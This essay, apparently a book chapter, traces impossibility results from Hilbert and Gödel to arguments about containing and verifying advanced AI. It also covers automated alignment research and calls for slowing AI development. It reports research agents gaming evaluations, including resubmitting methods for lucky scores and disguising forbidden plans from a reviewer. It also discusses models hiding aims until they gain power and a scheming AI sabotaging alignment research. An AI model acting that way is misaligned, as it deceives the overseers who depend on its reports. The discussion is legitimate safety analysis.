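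Around 1900 mathematicians found contradictions in the theories of sets on which they hoped to build the rest of mathematics. Critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer objected to all reasoning that treats an infinite collection as a finished whole. David Hilbert wanted to keep such reasoning and prove that it was safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, his plan of the early 1920s had two parts:

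1. Write all of mathematics as a formal system, in which every proof is a string of symbols that follows fixed rules.
2. Prove, using only "finitary" reasoning, that no such string ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Finitary reasoning deals with concrete signs that a person can inspect in full. If we write 2 as 11 and 3 as 111, anyone can see that joining them in either order gives 11111. A formal proof is also a finite string of signs, so Hilbert hoped that reasoning this simple could show that infinite mathematics never leads to a contradiction.

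The work seemed to be going well in 1928, when Hilbert told an international congress that his colleagues had proved the consistency of number theory, and that the proof for analysis, the theory behind calculus, lacked only one elementary theorem.

Two years later Kurt Gödel found that the plan couldn't work, and he published his proofs in 1931. He showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and that such a system can't prove its own consistency. The argument against Hilbert runs as follows:

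1. Give every string of symbols a code number. "This system is consistent" then becomes a statement about numbers, namely that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1.
2. Suppose someone had a finitary proof of that statement.
3. The system can express all finitary reasoning, so it would contain a translation of the proof.
4. The system would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel had shown to be impossible.

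Step 3 is an assumption, because Hilbert never defined "finitary" exactly. Gödel and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's assistant, at first left open whether it was true. Since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted it for the methods Hilbert's group had used.

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using one principle that goes beyond it. The principle is that every descent through a certain ordering ends. A simpler ordering with this property is pairs of whole numbers in dictionary order, where the first number counts before the second. A descent from (1, 0) could go next to (0, 5) or to (0, 1,000,000), so the number of steps can't be limited in advance, but the descent always ends. Gentzen gave each proof a place in his much longer ordering and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a lower place. Repeating this would produce a descent that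 never ends, so no such proof exists.

Logicians have since worked on "relativized" versions of the programme, in which they try to find out how far beyond finitary reasoning a consistency proof has to go. Sieg (1998) reports in *Proof theory* that most of classical analysis can be carried out in theories that are *conservative* over arithmetic, meaning they prove no arithmetical statement that arithmetic couldn't already prove. Anyone who trusts arithmetic can therefore use most of analysis without a new risk of contradiction.

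Gentzen's proof won't reassure a critic who doubts the ordering it uses, but the result on analysis gives working mathematicians much of what Hilbert had promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* notes that Hilbert's programme looks feasible if "finitary" is understood more broadly, though some consider that too great a departure from the original.

An impossibility proof applies only to the goal exactly as stated. In the unknown-difficulty model, it raises q, the chance that this goal is impossible, to 1. Researchers then have to check whether a weaker goal would serve their purpose.

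### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known impossibility argument about AI. A *superintelligence* is an AI system far more capable than the best human minds. The paper defines containing one as stopping it whenever its action would harm people and letting it act otherwise.

They start from Alan Turing's *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no program can correctly tell which will happen for every program and input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite. Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

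1. Take any program T and input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes.
4. A perfect harm-checker could therefore tell whether T finishes, for every T and I.
5. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Never harming anyone and being superintelligent are both such properties.

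To extend the argument from programs in general to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. Even then, the proof applies only to a checker that covers every case, always answers and never makes a mistake. They accept that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. A developer would probably accept a chance below one in a billion of missing a dangerous system. The paper's title is stronger than this result, but the abstract claims only that "total containment" is impossible. The word "total" was missing from the same sentence in an earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016).

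In that version they also pointed out that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubted that the same practical confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence. That worry is fair, but the reason for it is how capable and adaptable such a system would be, and the halting problem adds little to it.

One of their own examples shows that, despite the theorem, people can sometimes answer every question of a given size even when no method works for all sizes. A *busy beaver* is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best candidate known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rival programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that this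 candidate was the winner. Programs with six states are far harder to settle, and one known in 2016 ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, so a slightly larger case may still be hopeless in practice.

### Systems that people can check

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes a similar point about safety. Nobody can write a procedure that proves or refutes every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The response argues that developers need to check particular programs, and can write them to be easier to check. It also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons. The response doesn't claim that AI systems will be predictable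 in practice.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems to which the theorem does not apply. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, someone could test all 2ᴸ possible inputs. This could settle whether the network is aligned only in principle, because a 40-character message already has about 10⁹⁶ possible versions.

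A more practical proposal is a filter. A *judge* program checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one that it accepts. If the network and the judge both always finish, the combined system never produces an output that the judge would reject, and nobody has to analyse the network to guarantee this.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, the program that recognizes aligned outputs. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written this program, and they name this as the main practical difficulty. A judge that accepted only "I can't help with that" would be easy to write but useless, while writing one that could detect harmful code hidden in a long computer program would require solving much of the original problem.

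In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that limits on verifying alignment remain even if every machine is finite. He uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. Because there is no upper limit on the size of finite machines, he concludes that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably over all finite hardware configurations.

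A developer could give up completeness. Suppose 60 out of 100 proposed systems are safe, and a cautious checker approves 20 of those 60 and rejects everything else. The checker falls far short of Gumbau Mezquita's standard, but the developer would still have 20 safe systems to use. These theorems don't resolve the practical question of whether anyone can build such a checker for powerful AI.

Complexity theory can give more specific guidance because it measures how much work a goal takes. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a task in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they approximately agree on a set of objectives. He proves that agreement requires a minimum amount of communication, which grows with the number of objectives and participants. If either number is large enough, the task becomes impractical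 even for perfectly rational participants. He also gives procedures for reaching agreement that can be practical when both numbers are small. In this model, encoding all human values is impractical, but agreeing on a short list of the most important ones may be feasible. The result depends on treating alignment as agreement, so it doesn't cover a system that agrees and then acts differently.

### Arguments that don't depend on one theorem

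In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects arguments and evidence from several fields that people can't fully control advanced AI, and points out that nobody has formally established that they can. One of his arguments, from *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is a paradox about a perfectly obedient AI that is ordered to disobey. If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys, so perfect obedience is impossible.

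The paradox rules out obedience to every possible order, including contradictory ones, but no user needs that. Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. A failed impossibility proof doesn't show that control is possible, and developers who build a superintelligence are betting that it is. His evidence that many kinds of perfect knowledge about AI are unattainable should also make people less confident in any single safeguard, though it doesn't show how much control they could have.

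Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) that people can never know whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves, and that safety tests give at best an illusion of success. He bases this on the limits of observation. Every emerald anyone has seen fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Likewise, a language model that has passed every test could be permanently helpful, or helpful only until 2030, or only until 2031, and so on without end. Arvan applies the same argument to research on a model's internal workings, because researchers have to interpret those from observations too.

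The argument shows that tests can't make anyone certain. But it applies equally to bridges, medicines and emeralds, which people rely on without certainty. The endless number of misaligned possibilities doesn't make misalignment likely either. If the first has a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and each later one is half as likely as the one before, their total probability is only 1%.

Arvan is right that passing a test can't distinguish an aligned model from one that will misbehave only later, because both would pass. The funder in the first worked example had the same problem, since either an impossible goal or a bad approach could explain ten years without a result. AI is a worse case than emeralds, because a model with hidden aims has a reason to behave well until it has more power. People need evidence that would differ between the possibilities. For example, a model that will change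 its behaviour in 2030 must have some mechanism for detecting the date, and a careful search that finds no such mechanism makes the change less likely.

None of these arguments justifies a q close to 1 for alignment in the sense developers need, but together they are good reasons not to plan on a universal checker that certifies any finished system. CSER and Melo both recommend designing systems to be checkable from the start, but today's leading models are huge trained networks that nobody designed that way. Replacing them with checkable systems might be possible but take too long.

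### Learning how hard the problem is

One measure of alignment's difficulty is the time people would need to build AGI if they waited until they were 95% confident that it was safe, divided by the time until someone builds AGI anyway. If AGI is five years away, a ratio of 1.2 means that safety needs one extra year, and a ratio of 3 means that it needs ten. A brief slowdown would be enough to gain one year, but governments would have to enforce a long halt to gain ten.

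People have to choose a policy even if they don't know the ratio. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that alignment has a 60% chance of being moderately hard and a 40% chance of being very hard, and that the chances of avoiding catastrophe are as follows.

| Policy | If moderately hard | If very hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the present schedule | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| Seek a long halt | 55% | 30% | 45% |

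The present schedule is slightly better overall. If people could first learn how hard the problem is, they would choose research in the moderate case and a halt in the harder one, and their overall chance would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%. That knowledge would add 10 percentage points, although it wouldn't solve any part of the problem. Research that raised the 80% to 83% would add only 1.8 points.

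Economists call this difference the *value of information*. It shrinks when the information is unreliable. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whichever case was true, would be worth 5 points. One that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after a warning, halting would look no better than keeping the present schedule.

Decision-makers also have to find the information persuasive. If governments would act on a correct warning only one time in five, perfect knowledge would be worth 2 points, barely more than the extra research. Researchers who study the difficulty therefore need evidence that outsiders can check, which may be harder to get than evidence that convinces a specialist.

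Measuring a problem is often easier than solving it, as physicists found with Joseph Weber's bar detectors for gravitational waves. Alignment researchers could look for predictions about present systems that optimists and pessimists disagree on, or try to produce a suspected failure in a small model. Evan Hubinger has lowered one of his estimates because of evidence of this kind. Other evidence may arrive too late, as Anthropic warned about its pessimistic scenario.

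### What a delay would buy

A delay helps only if people do something useful with it. Paul Christiano thinks even a very successful effort to buy time would probably gain months or years, not decades, and that the chaos he expects would use up some of that time. AI systems could do much of the work, but even very competent ones would have trouble dividing some problems into parts that many copies could solve at once. People might also need a long time to understand AI-written solutions in an unfamiliar area well enough to trust them.

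Suppose a research project would take people six years: two to decide what to try and judge the results, and four to run experiments. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast but speeds up nothing else, the project takes 2 + 0.4, or 2.4 years, so a two-year delay isn't enough. If researchers had done half of the thinking beforehand, the project would take 1.4 years and fit within the delay.

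This is the best reason to start on a fundamental approach now, even for someone who expects AI to do most of the research later. The reason is weaker if AI also becomes good at the thinking and people can check its conclusions quickly.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much of this work AI can already do. They used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to run research agents that tried to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised as something else. For each fault the procedure was as follows:

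1. Four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.
2. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
3. A monitor rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
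4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the fault. It disqualified models that had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If the original model scored 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, where 1 is perfect, the method closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, so they couldn't succeed by neglecting a test. Closing 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third gives a mean of zero, while closing 40% on all three gives 40%.

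The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. Their top method also beat the original model every time on a test the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in longer automated audits.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person cost $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

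That comparison favours the agents because the people had to submit an idea without testing or improving it, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is, which is the optimizer's curse again. They treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

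In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. The early version had already learned from some alignment data, and the audit covered only the same ten faults, so the remaining gap in overall alignment could be much larger than seven points.

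The monitors caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these cases became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and nobody can count the cases the monitors missed.

The automated researchers also tended to choose similar methods. To stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users, 98% of their methods retrained it on its own better answers, an idea that builds on a 2023 paper. This similarity did no visible harm here, but thousands of automated researchers might give a field far fewer independent approaches than their number suggests.

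The study's greatest limit is that good tests already existed for every fault in it. There are no such tests for ARC's harder questions, such as how to reward a model for keeping a diamond safe and not just for making it look safe. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to finish the hard conceptual part of alignment in time, and thinks a result like this one was 95% likely if it will and perhaps 70% likely if it won't. The study should raise their estimate only to about 37%.

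In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could fail because a scheming AI sabotages it or because nobody finds a solution. In the second case, people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then confidently release a misaligned system. Good scores on checkable tasks don't rule this out, because alignment involves many vague tasks that are hard to supervise.

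Chen and colleagues write that some failures will have no test because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only during work that lasts for days, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, even with automated researchers working on both. The study makes it more reasonable to leave fixing known faults to AI and have people look for unknown faults and decide how to measure them.

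### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to match that.

Others disagreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Case-by-case delays have fewer drawbacks than a general slowdown if companies can recognize a dangerous model in time, but people are unsure whether they can. A general slowdown postpones the benefits of AI and may help a less careful developer catch up.

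In the example above, suppose a one-year slowdown lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1 percentage point because a careless rival gains ground. If nobody uses the year well, the slowdown does harm. If the year allows a study of alignment's difficulty that is right 80% of the time, and governments would act on the result, the slowdown raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a net 4 points. Evaluators inside the companies could help with the study, since outsiders now depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. MIRI, which had already turned to policy work, wants a much longer halt because its leaders think they know how hard alignment is. Someone less sure can support a shorter slowdown if it comes with a plan to study the question.
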